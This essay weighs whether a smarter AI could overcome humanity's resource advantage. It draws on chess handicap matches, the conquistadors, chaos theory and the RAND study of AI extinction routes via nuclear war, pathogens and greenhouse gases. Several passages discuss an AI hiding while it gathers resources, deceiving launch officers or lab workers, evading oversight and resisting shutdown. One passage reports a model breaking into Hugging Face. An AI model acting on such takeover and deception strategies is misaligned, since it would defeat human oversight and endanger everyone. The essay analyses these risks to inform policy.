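### A forecast and an experiment

Elo ratings measure how well people and programs play chess. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Masters have ratings of around 2,200, grandmasters usually 2,500 or more, and the best engines about 3,500.

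Players also give the pieces conventional values, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. If each pawn's worth of material is equivalent to 200 rating points, an engine rated 3,500 that plays without its queen should perform like a human rated 1,700 and lose badly to a grandmaster.

titotal, whose own rating is about 1,100, tested this kind of reasoning against Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3,550. With all the pieces on the board, the formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million. With Stockfish's queen missing, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever he could. At the start he had 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides exchanged all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

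Smaller handicaps helped titotal much less. He won about half his games when Stockfish had no bishops. When it was missing only a rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he drew, and he needed another 30 games to win one, even though a rook is conventionally worth only one point less than two bishops. He thinks this is because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, so at first he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time he could use his extra rook, he had lost most of his lead. A government might have the same trouble with an army that takes weeks to mobilise.

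The value of a handicap, like that of any extra resource, also depends on how well the player who receives it can use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1,800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away by mistake. As a child, titotal often lost to his father, a strong player, even when his father played without a queen.

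### Engines trained for handicaps

Stockfish played titotal as it would play another engine. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing itself, has versions designed for handicap games against people. The early ones used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the version that starts without a queen performed at about 1,800 on Lichess in fairly slow games, close to the forecast from piece values. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat the version that starts without a knight.

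The developers then retrained the network on games in which the old version, playing without a knight, faced an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). The new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by a wide margin. It also beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). The handicap was the same as before and the human was about as strong, but the engine had become better at playing against a person from a bad position.

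| Human side | Date | Missing piece | Human's starting time | Engine wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes | 1 | 5 | 2 |
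| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | From February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes | 18 | 8 | 5 |

The Jerusalem match was the strictest of these tests. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes players who met at a chess club, mostly used real boards and competed for prize money, which made cheating difficult and gave them a reason to try hard. The engine took only seconds over each move and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a rating of 2,321, about 155 points above the players' average of 2,166. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and were probably better than their official ratings, in which case the engine's true level was higher.

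No human won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which uses Stockfish to judge each move. Some players scored 94% and only drew, and some scored more than 90% and lost. The measure partly creates this pattern, because anyone who keeps a winning position throughout has by definition made no serious mistake. Even so, the scores show how little room for error an extra rook gave the players.

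In 2026 the developers tried a much larger handicap, in which the engine gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that they offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Players first had three minutes for the whole game, and the engine scored more than 86% against the international masters and grandmaster who tried. The organisers then added one second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower pace, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, winning by 20 points to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

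The forecast from piece values failed badly for very fast games. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, could only draw a match against the version of Leela without a queen in bullet chess, where each side has a minute or so. By late 2025 a player needed to be almost as good as an international master to break even with that version in blitz. titotal would almost certainly lose to it. But the forecast is probably still right about a grandmaster with several hours to think, because at that pace the engine is only as strong as an international master even when all it gives up is a rook.

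### Why it pays to expect mistakes

Suppose an engine is losing and has two possible moves. One is solid and gives it a 10% chance of escaping. The other is a trap that loses at once to one precise reply but wins against any other. If the opponent is a person who finds that reply one time in four, the trap wins 75% of the time. An engine that assumes perfect play will still choose the solid move, because a perfect opponent would always find the reply, and it will usually lose.

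Programs like Leela usually search by building a tree of possible continuations, visiting one new position at a time. If one of the opponent's replies turns out to be strong, the search sends more and more of its visits there. With enough computing, most visits go to the reply that defeats each trap, so the program stops setting traps. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search models the opponent. After a fixed number of visits *N* to a position where the opponent is to move, the search fixes the probability of each reply *a* at *N*(*a*)/*N*, where *N*(*a*) is the number of those visits that went to *a*. If three replies received five, three and two of ten visits, their probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, even if further search shows that the third reply ruins the program's plan. Meanwhile, the search keeps improving the program's own moves.

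Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent. When the program examined 100 positions per move, the standard method won 23% of the games and the new one won 37%. At 800 positions, they won 35% and 58%. At 20,000, the standard method fell back to 25%, while the new one rose to 82%. The extra computing hurt the standard method because it made the program more precise at predicting a perfect opponent's moves, and its actual opponent was imperfect. Against people online, the new method raised the program's rating by about 150 points.

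People make enough mistakes to exploit. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that people rated about 1,500 turn good positions into wins less reliably than engines with the same rating.

An engine that plays for mistakes gives up some safety. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but can't exploit anyone else. A player who always picks paper will beat an opponent who favours rock, until that opponent switches to scissors. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a much weaker player than Nakamura, found a partial answer of this kind to the version without a rook. In the discussion under *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he describes drawing five of his 14 games and losing the other nine. In three draws that he posted, he locked most of the pawns together and moved a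 knight or his king back and forth until the position repeated. A draw like this might be good enough for people who only want to contain an AI, though they would have to achieve it every time.

Kaufman doubts that human weaknesses explain all of the engine's success. The engine avoids even exchanges, which he thinks is right for the side with less material against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

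### Why time helps the human

The engine won in Jerusalem mostly through complications that a master can usually work out given enough time. At rook odds, its performance rating was 2,909 in blitz against top grandmasters but 2,321 in the slow games, nearly 600 points lower. The usual difference in quality between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points by Leela Chess Zero's estimate, so time seems to matter even more than usual in handicap games.

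Benjamin was 60 years old and rated 2,473 when he won his match by 4.5 to 3.5, with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds per move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* attributes his two wins to closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long troubled engines. In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then the world's second-highest-rated player, lost to the same program by 8.5 to 0.5 the day after the match. Caruana had the same handicap as Benjamin but only three minutes a game, plus two seconds per move.

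Even one extra second per move can matter. When the engine had given a queen for a knight, beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second raised the available time from three minutes to more than four. The engine's performance fell by over 100 points, although many of its opponents had also had practice by then.

If people could take months to respond to an AI, their larger resources would count for more than if they had minutes. But an AI can use extra time too. Leela was taking only about a second per move. After the first day of Benjamin's match, its operators raised its limit from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000. It didn't lose again, though five games are too few to show that the higher limit was the reason.

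### How far to trust the results

The internet games probably make the engine look better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing keep playing because they find it interesting. Players also copy the engine's fast pace, which makes them play worse than they do against humans. A commenter adds that players may resign too easily, since the games don't affect their ratings and the engine always accepts a rematch. The author guesses that these effects inflate the engine's estimated ratings by a couple hundred points.

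Jerusalem avoided most of these problems, but 31 games is a small sample. If the games were independent, the 95% range from chance alone would be roughly 2,220 to 2,460 around the rating of 2,321. The main conclusion holds even at the bottom of that range, which is still a master's rating for a player without a rook.

Practice is harder to allow for. Xiong said his many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped him, and a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* played about 70 games against that version before his score rose above 50%. Humanity might not get a second chance against an AI that tried to take over. The AI might not get one either, whereas Leela's developers could learn what works against people from hundreds of thousands of games.

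### What chess leaves out

In chess, both players can see the whole board, the pieces move only in known ways, and the game starts at an agreed time. Titotal accepts that a real conflict involves secrets, many more strategies, new technologies and people who change sides, all of which favour the more intelligent party. But he also thinks the difference in resources could be far larger than a queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on humans for electricity and computers. He adds that intelligence would be of limited help against a missile on its way to the AI's servers.

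One reader replies that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest. It could spend years quietly gaining resources, like a chess player winning back a queen before the opponent knew the game had begun. This is probably the most important difference from chess, because the size of the handicap depends on when the fight starts, and the AI may be able to choose. But the longer it hid, the more likely it would be to get caught. If the chance of discovery were 5% each month, the chance within three years would be about 84%. The AI would have to keep the monthly risk very low or finish quickly.

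Greater intelligence also helps less when there are few options to choose from. Another commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat the engine when it had neither bishops nor knights. With so few pieces left, the engine had few possible moves, and near the end he could check that he was safe against each of them. An AI that can only answer mathematics questions is similarly limited, while one with money, internet access and employees has many more options.

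The human players also had no computer to help them. The organisers refused to pay anyone they suspected of using an engine. A person with a rook's advantage and Stockfish's advice would presumably win easily. titotal similarly suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might help them defeat a much more intelligent one. This depends on whether the weaker system would really be on their side.

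### Cortés and Pizarro

The conquests of Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro involved secrets, new weapons and changes of side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats both conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within two and a half years he had captured the capital of an empire of millions. In 1532 Pizarro used 168 men to seize the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Both men were far from home and at first knew little about the societies they were attacking.

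Neither Cortés nor Pizarro won with Spaniards alone. Tens of thousands of Cortés's fighters came from peoples who resented Aztec rule, smallpox killed a large part of the population, and the Incas had just been through a civil war. The allies only slightly weaken the comparison with AI, because a clever AI might also recruit its enemy's enemies. Smallpox is a stronger objection, since Cortés had not planned the epidemic and could not have counted on it.

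The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survivors reached Mexico City. Anyone estimating an AI's chances from the conquistadors would have to count failed expeditions like this one.

A deeper problem is that the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that this strengthens the comparison, since a real difference in intelligence should give an even larger advantage. But the Spaniards had steel, horses, ships and experience of earlier conquests, all of which are resources. Their conquests show that a small force with better technology and organisation can sometimes defeat a huge population. This applies to an AI only if it could get a comparable lead in technology before people stopped it. It would start with less than Cortés in one respect,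 because its opponents would own the computers it ran on.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some things are unpredictable however intelligent the predictor is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in the first measurement is *ε*, then after a time *t* it has grown to about *ε*e<sup>*λt*</sup>, where *λ* measures how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *Δ*, which happens at

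*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*ε*).

The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy, so making the measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only ln(1,000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*, to the forecast, however accurate the measurement was before. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement adds about ten days, and a millionfold improvement adds about twenty.

Suppose, for example, that each bounce of a pinball makes the uncertainty in its path ten times larger. A player who measures the ball's position a thousand times more precisely can then foresee only three more bounces. Someone who knew the position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, would be off by a centimetre after eight bounces. Quantum uncertainty limits how precise the measurement can be.

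AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show how much room there is to improve on human skill. There is none in noughts and crosses and a lot in chess. Pinball leaves little room for better planning because no player can foresee more than a few bounces, though a machine could still react faster. Weather is also hard to predict far ahead, and detailed forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

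This rules out stories in which a superintelligent AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons. No mind could plan such a chain in advance. Plans that the AI can correct along the way are still possible. As a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out, an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. People also build houses that can cope with many kinds of weather instead of forecasting the weather a year ahead.

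Another commenter goes further and argues that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push can have an enormous effect. This is true only for someone who can measure the system well and keep pushing it. Others can push back, and they may need much less intelligence to do so if they respond more often. An AI that relies on steering also has to stay in contact with the system, which gives people more chances to notice the AI and cut it off.

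### Predicting and manipulating people

Chaos may also limit how well an AI could manipulate a person. One imagined method is to simulate the person's brain, test thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that works. According to AI Impacts, errors in chaotic networks of neurons grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second. Measuring such a network a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend the prediction by less than seven seconds. But only some of the brain's activity is chaotic, and a person's general habits can be predictable even when their next thought is not.

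AI Impacts concludes that the best methods of persuasion may be rules of thumb, and that their effectiveness could have a fairly low limit. One reader objects that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time without simulating anybody's brain. The chess engine Leela's results support this objection. Leela can estimate roughly how often people go wrong in certain kinds of position, and it creates many such positions, but it can't predict which mistake a particular grandmaster will make, or when. An AI could use the same approach on a million employees or voters, because it would need only some of them to respond as intended.

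### Physical and computational limits

Physics limits thinking as well as prediction, but the limit seems far away. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information. AI Impacts used it to calculate that a computer running on as much power as a brain could perform at most about 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second. Karnofsky assumed that one human-level AI needs 10<sup>14</sup>. If he is right, a computer at the limit could run at least 100 million of them on the power of one brain. No existing computer comes close to this limit, and nobody knows whether his figure is right, so the calculation shows only that the limit on energy use would not keep AI close to the human level.

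More computing power often brings diminishing returns, though. If each chess position has 20 legal moves, looking one move further ahead by brute force takes 20 times as much work, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about 2.3 moves. Strong engines do much better by ignoring most of the possibilities. Much of their skill comes from this selectivity, and there is no simple formula for how much it can improve.

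### Long-term plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less the further ahead someone has to plan. A cleverer planner can make use of detailed predictions in the short term, but over several years everyone has to fall back on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work they think involves planning further ahead. On this view, an AI in charge of a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who has AI advisers for the shorter-term tasks.

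The Swedish data are weak evidence for this. Medicine and law select people through examinations, while voters and company boards also look for charm, contacts and ambition. AI Impacts makes a similar point about charisma, and adds that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world is itself intellectually difficult. It accepts that extra intelligence probably helps less over long horizons, but thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

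A long-term plan also doesn't require long-term prediction if the planner can keep revising it. Suppose two companies start at the same size and make 50 decisions in a row, and one gains 5% more from each decision without ever looking beyond the next. If the gains compound, it ends up more than 11 times as large as the other. Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger where an early choice can't be undone, or where results arrive too late to learn from.

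Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that Heninger and Johnson conflate two claims. He agrees that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but thinks it could still be far more capable than humans. His example is an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people could do working together at 100 times human speed. It couldn't forecast next year's weather, but it would still be vastly more capable than humanity. That seems right, and it counters the hope that chaos will keep AI near our level. But Byrnes also gives his AI trillions of robot bodies around the world. His example shows how far an AI with enormous resources could surpass us, but not how it would get those resources while people still controlled nearly everything.

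## What it would take to kill everyone

Byrnes assumes at the outset that his AI has trillions of robots. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, instead supposed that an AI wanted to kill every human being and asked what capabilities it would need to succeed. Theirs is the most detailed attempt to answer that question.

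### The RAND study

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains how researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They considered only disasters that would leave no survivors, and did not ask whether an AI would try to cause one.

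They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but even an AI that launched them all couldn't target everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland. Vermeer adds that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, but much less ash might still ruin harvests for years. The study concludes only that some people would survive a nuclear war, in which billions might still die.

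The team also considered how an AI might start such a war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could take over the systems without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times, the study found that safeguards rule this out "at present", though that could change if AI enters the decision chain. Even if those safeguards weakened, the finding that a war would leave survivors would still hold.

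The team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

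A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. Both figures assume that everyone catches it. If just 0.1% of people avoided infection, more than eight million would survive however deadly the disease was. Extinction therefore depends much more on reaching the last communities than on making a disease slightly more lethal. However, the number of survivors can overstate the chance of recovery, because they could be too scattered to find each other. If one person in 10,000 survived, a town of 20,000 would have two people left, and they might not find anyone else. According to the RAND report, a small population without a working society would also be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

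The clearest threat came from geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable, but were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

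Production on that scale would be very hard to hide. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that somebody was breaking an international ban on an ozone-destroying chemical, after they noticed an unexplained rise in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year. Releasing 300 million tonnes of a gas over 20 years would mean 15 million tonnes a year, more than a thousand times as much. If an attacker secretly stockpiled the gas instead, somebody would probably still notice the factories, suppliers and staff needed to make it.

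The authors think a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to be so close to perfect. If two methods each spared one person in 10,000, and chance alone decided who survived, the two together would leave about 80 people alive. But someone on a remote island might well escape both, so the real number could be far higher.

### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to kill everyone unless it had all four things in this table, only one of which depends mainly on intelligence.

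| Requirement | What intelligence could contribute | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Nothing, since this is an inclination | How developers train the AI and what its users ask for |
| Control of key physical systems | Skill at hacking and planning | Which systems an outsider can reach, and who grants access |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Most of it | Contact with the right people, and enough time |
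| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | Designs and plans | Robots, electricity, spare parts and the time to build them |

The physical requirements may become easier to meet even if AI doesn't improve. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If companies sell that many robots for ordinary reasons, an AI that takes them over won't have to build its own.

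It isn't clear that an AI would need all four in every case. The powerful greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. The study's list of minimum capabilities for geoengineering, as The Sociable gives it, doesn't include surviving without human maintainers. That requirement is much more convincing for disease. The people who run power stations and data centres would be among the first to die, and the AI would still have to find isolated communities. By then, according to the study, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

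### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, people began to argue publicly about these practical questions. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that companies are racing towards AI that improves itself. Hubinger supported him, and journalists began asking how software could kill more than eight billion people. CNN asked people on both sides, and Scripps News published CNN's article as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

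Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that an AI could get people to do the physical work. Researchers already ask AI which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that a design is only the beginning. He compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one piece in the wrong place makes everything collapse. If biology were easier than that, he said, drug design would be easier too. He added that anyone can find plans for chemical weapons on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the materials.

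History partly supports Xing's argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people when it might have killed thousands. The attack shows that controls on materials can fail, but that practical difficulties can then limit the damage. Xing's argument is weaker as a claim about the future, because it describes how hard the work is for people now, and he gives no reason why a better AI couldn't make it easier.

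Even if Larsen is right and Xing is wrong, the result might be a global catastrophe rather than extinction. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800. To kill everyone, the AI would also have to kill the people in the communities that had cut themselves off, and tricking a laboratory worker wouldn't help with that. In RAND's pathogen scenario, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, humans oversee and carry out the attack, so the AI would have to keep its human helpers working while the people around them died.

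Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks a self-improving AI might not need to trick a person into helping it, because it could use an automated biological laboratory. He is also worried by Elon Musk's plan to build robots that can make more robots. Soares says that once robots can build power stations and robot factories, they are in a sense a new mechanical form of life, and people may pass the point of no return without noticing.

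Such robots could let an AI keep going without human maintainers, but how soon depends on how quickly they multiply. If 10,000 robots doubled in number every year, there would be more than ten million after ten years. If they doubled every five years, reaching that number would take fifty years. Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the Optimus robot, let alone for having Optimus robots build one another. A slow start is only partly reassuring, because people would be paying for the growth and so might not treat it as a warning.

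To be self-sufficient, an AI would also need more than robots. Chip factories depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers, and people or machines have to mine the materials, transport them and repair the equipment. An AI could delay some of this work by running on existing chips. Analysts could measure progress towards self-sufficiency by estimating the hours of human work needed to produce each chip and each unit of electricity. If both figures fell towards zero, Soares's point of no return would be getting close.

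Soares also disputes that an AI would have to want people dead. If AIs have a goal that more computers would serve, and don't care about humans, he expects them to make the world uninhabitable for humans. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the two views are compatible because Soares is describing a different scenario. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing forests, but it took a great deal of clearing. An AI that killed everyone as a side effect would need an industry big enough to ruin the whole planet for us, which would take many more machines than killing people deliberately.

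Soares thinks the details don't matter, because he expects a self-improving AI to find methods beyond human imagination. He fears an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. Xing calls this sort of argument "handwaving". He thinks it is fine in a debate, but he wants laws and policies to rest on a chain of physical evidence. Like Russell's chimpanzees, we may fail to imagine a method that exists. But starting from "almost nothing" is a strong claim about the physical world, and an AI's intelligence isn't enough to establish it. Somebody has to show that the AI could get from a rented server to a factory before people stopped it.

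Heidy Khlaaf, who had objected that extinction claims are untestable, also pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. This isolation makes an attack harder, but one helpful or careless person can defeat it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, got in on a USB drive. An AI that deceived leaders into ordering a launch wouldn't have to get past the isolation. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, agreed that AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, but he thinks the main danger is still the weapons themselves.

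Some critics suspect the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the arguments are science fiction and help AI companies recruit. Recruitment might explain why the companies repeat the arguments, but it doesn't affect whether a given mechanism would work. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarises a more useful objection from a contributor to MIT Technology Review, who sees no realistic pathway from present-day capabilities to killing everyone. Soares and Larsen could accept this, since they are talking about AI that doesn't exist yet.

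### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply to the RAND study. The Observatory objects that RAND considered only three methods, when a smarter AI might use others. Its main objection is that RAND imagined an AI trying to cause extinction without first taking control, whereas those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and can then do as they like. An AI that had taken control this way could wipe people out by any method it chose, over centuries if necessary.

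The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The percentage makes conquest look too easy, because a German army was already fighting its way across the country and an AI would need some equivalent. The occupation ended after five years, when armies from outside drove the Germans out, but there would be no outside armies if an AI controlled the whole world.

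The RAND hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a takeover followed by extermination is relevant to it. One commenter on the reply objects that this changes the question, because RAND deliberately chose to study methods of extinction and losing control doesn't make a nuclear weapon any deadlier. That is true of the weapon, but a takeover would remove several of the other obstacles that the RAND team relied on. An AI in charge could order people to build a chemical factory instead of having to hide one. It could keep track of remote communities before it attacked them. It could also have humans build the robots that would replace them, so the long time this takes would no longer protect anybody.

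The reply therefore answers part of the study, but it doesn't show that an AI could take control in the first place. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the media, or steal money and hire people, but admits this is speculative. Someone who doubts that an AI could deceive enough people to spread a disease unnoticed may equally doubt that it could deceive enough people to run the world.

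The argument that there is no deadline also depends on people never regaining control. Suppose an AI is in charge, and each year there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone and a 2% chance that people overthrow it. The chance that it eventually kills everyone is then 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. If people have no chance of overthrowing it, the figure rises to almost 100% over a long enough period. Unlimited time makes extinction possible for an AI that couldn't kill everyone quickly, but the chance is still zero if the AI never has a reason to do it.

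The reply changes the question when it treats loss of control as the most important harm. A permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe by definition, even if nobody dies. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes how people might gradually hand over decisions to AI, as Sotala also imagines, or be kept as its pets. People who care most about whether humanity directs its own future may think these outcomes nearly as bad as extinction, though those who care mainly about survival will find them far better.

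### Which harm to measure

Public estimates often don't separate extinction from other catastrophes. Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans, so readers can tell little from these numbers about whether the two disagree.

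The choice of threshold also affects which capabilities people should watch. Axios lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could escape human control: planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these requires an army of robots, so an AI could become able to take control while it still depended on people to keep the power on. The lack of robots protects us from extinction only while we can still decide whether to build them. This seems to me the best reason to treat loss of control as the threshold to watch, even for someone who cares only about survival. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems first push people aside and then exterminate them in the 2030s.

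Loss of control is harder to define and test for than extinction. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs would be best. Researchers have proposed signs such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself, but a model may behave differently during testing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, but it came out early in the year, before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July. Breaking into one company is very far from controlling the world, but getting into a real system without permission is on Axios's list.

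Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would make extinction less likely whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group, so even people who doubt the argument about AI have reason to support them. They would help much less against an AI that had already taken control, because it would also control the inspections.

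## Deciding when the worst case has no known probability

The RAND researchers couldn't rule out that a disease spread by AI would kill everyone, but they couldn't say how likely that was. Governments still have to decide whether to let companies build more capable AI, so they need a way to weigh a terrible outcome against ordinary benefits when nobody knows how likely it is.

### Expected value and maximin

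Suppose a government can either let a company go ahead with a powerful AI or restrict the AI. If the government restricts it, people keep the benefits of weaker systems whether or not the powerful one would have been harmful. The table gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units.

| | The AI is harmless | The AI does worldwide harm |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | 60 | 60 |

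To find the expected value of an option, the government multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If *p* is the chance of harm, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*. This drops below 60 once *p* passes about 0.4% (40/10,100). At 0.1%, going ahead is worth about 90, so the government should allow it. At 1%, it is worth −1, so the government should restrict the AI.

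The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. The worst outcome of going ahead is −10,000 and the worst outcome of restricting is 60, so the rule favours restriction at any chance of harm above zero, even one in a trillion.

With these values, the two rules disagree only if the chance of harm is between zero and 0.4%. Anyone who thinks it is at least 1% would reach the same decision without maximin. Most of the public estimates are well above that, but the study of 89 people with good forecasting records put the chance of human extinction this century at 0.38%. At that figure, going ahead has an expected value of 61.6, compared with 60 for not going ahead. Raising the loss from 10,000 to 10,500 would reverse the result, so people who agree about the odds may still disagree about the policy because they value the outcomes differently.

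The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* deals with cases where nobody can estimate *p*. It starts from a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew independently in 1921. A roulette player faces *risk*, because the odds are known. Under *uncertainty*, people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving them probabilities. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist would name a probability if pressed, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

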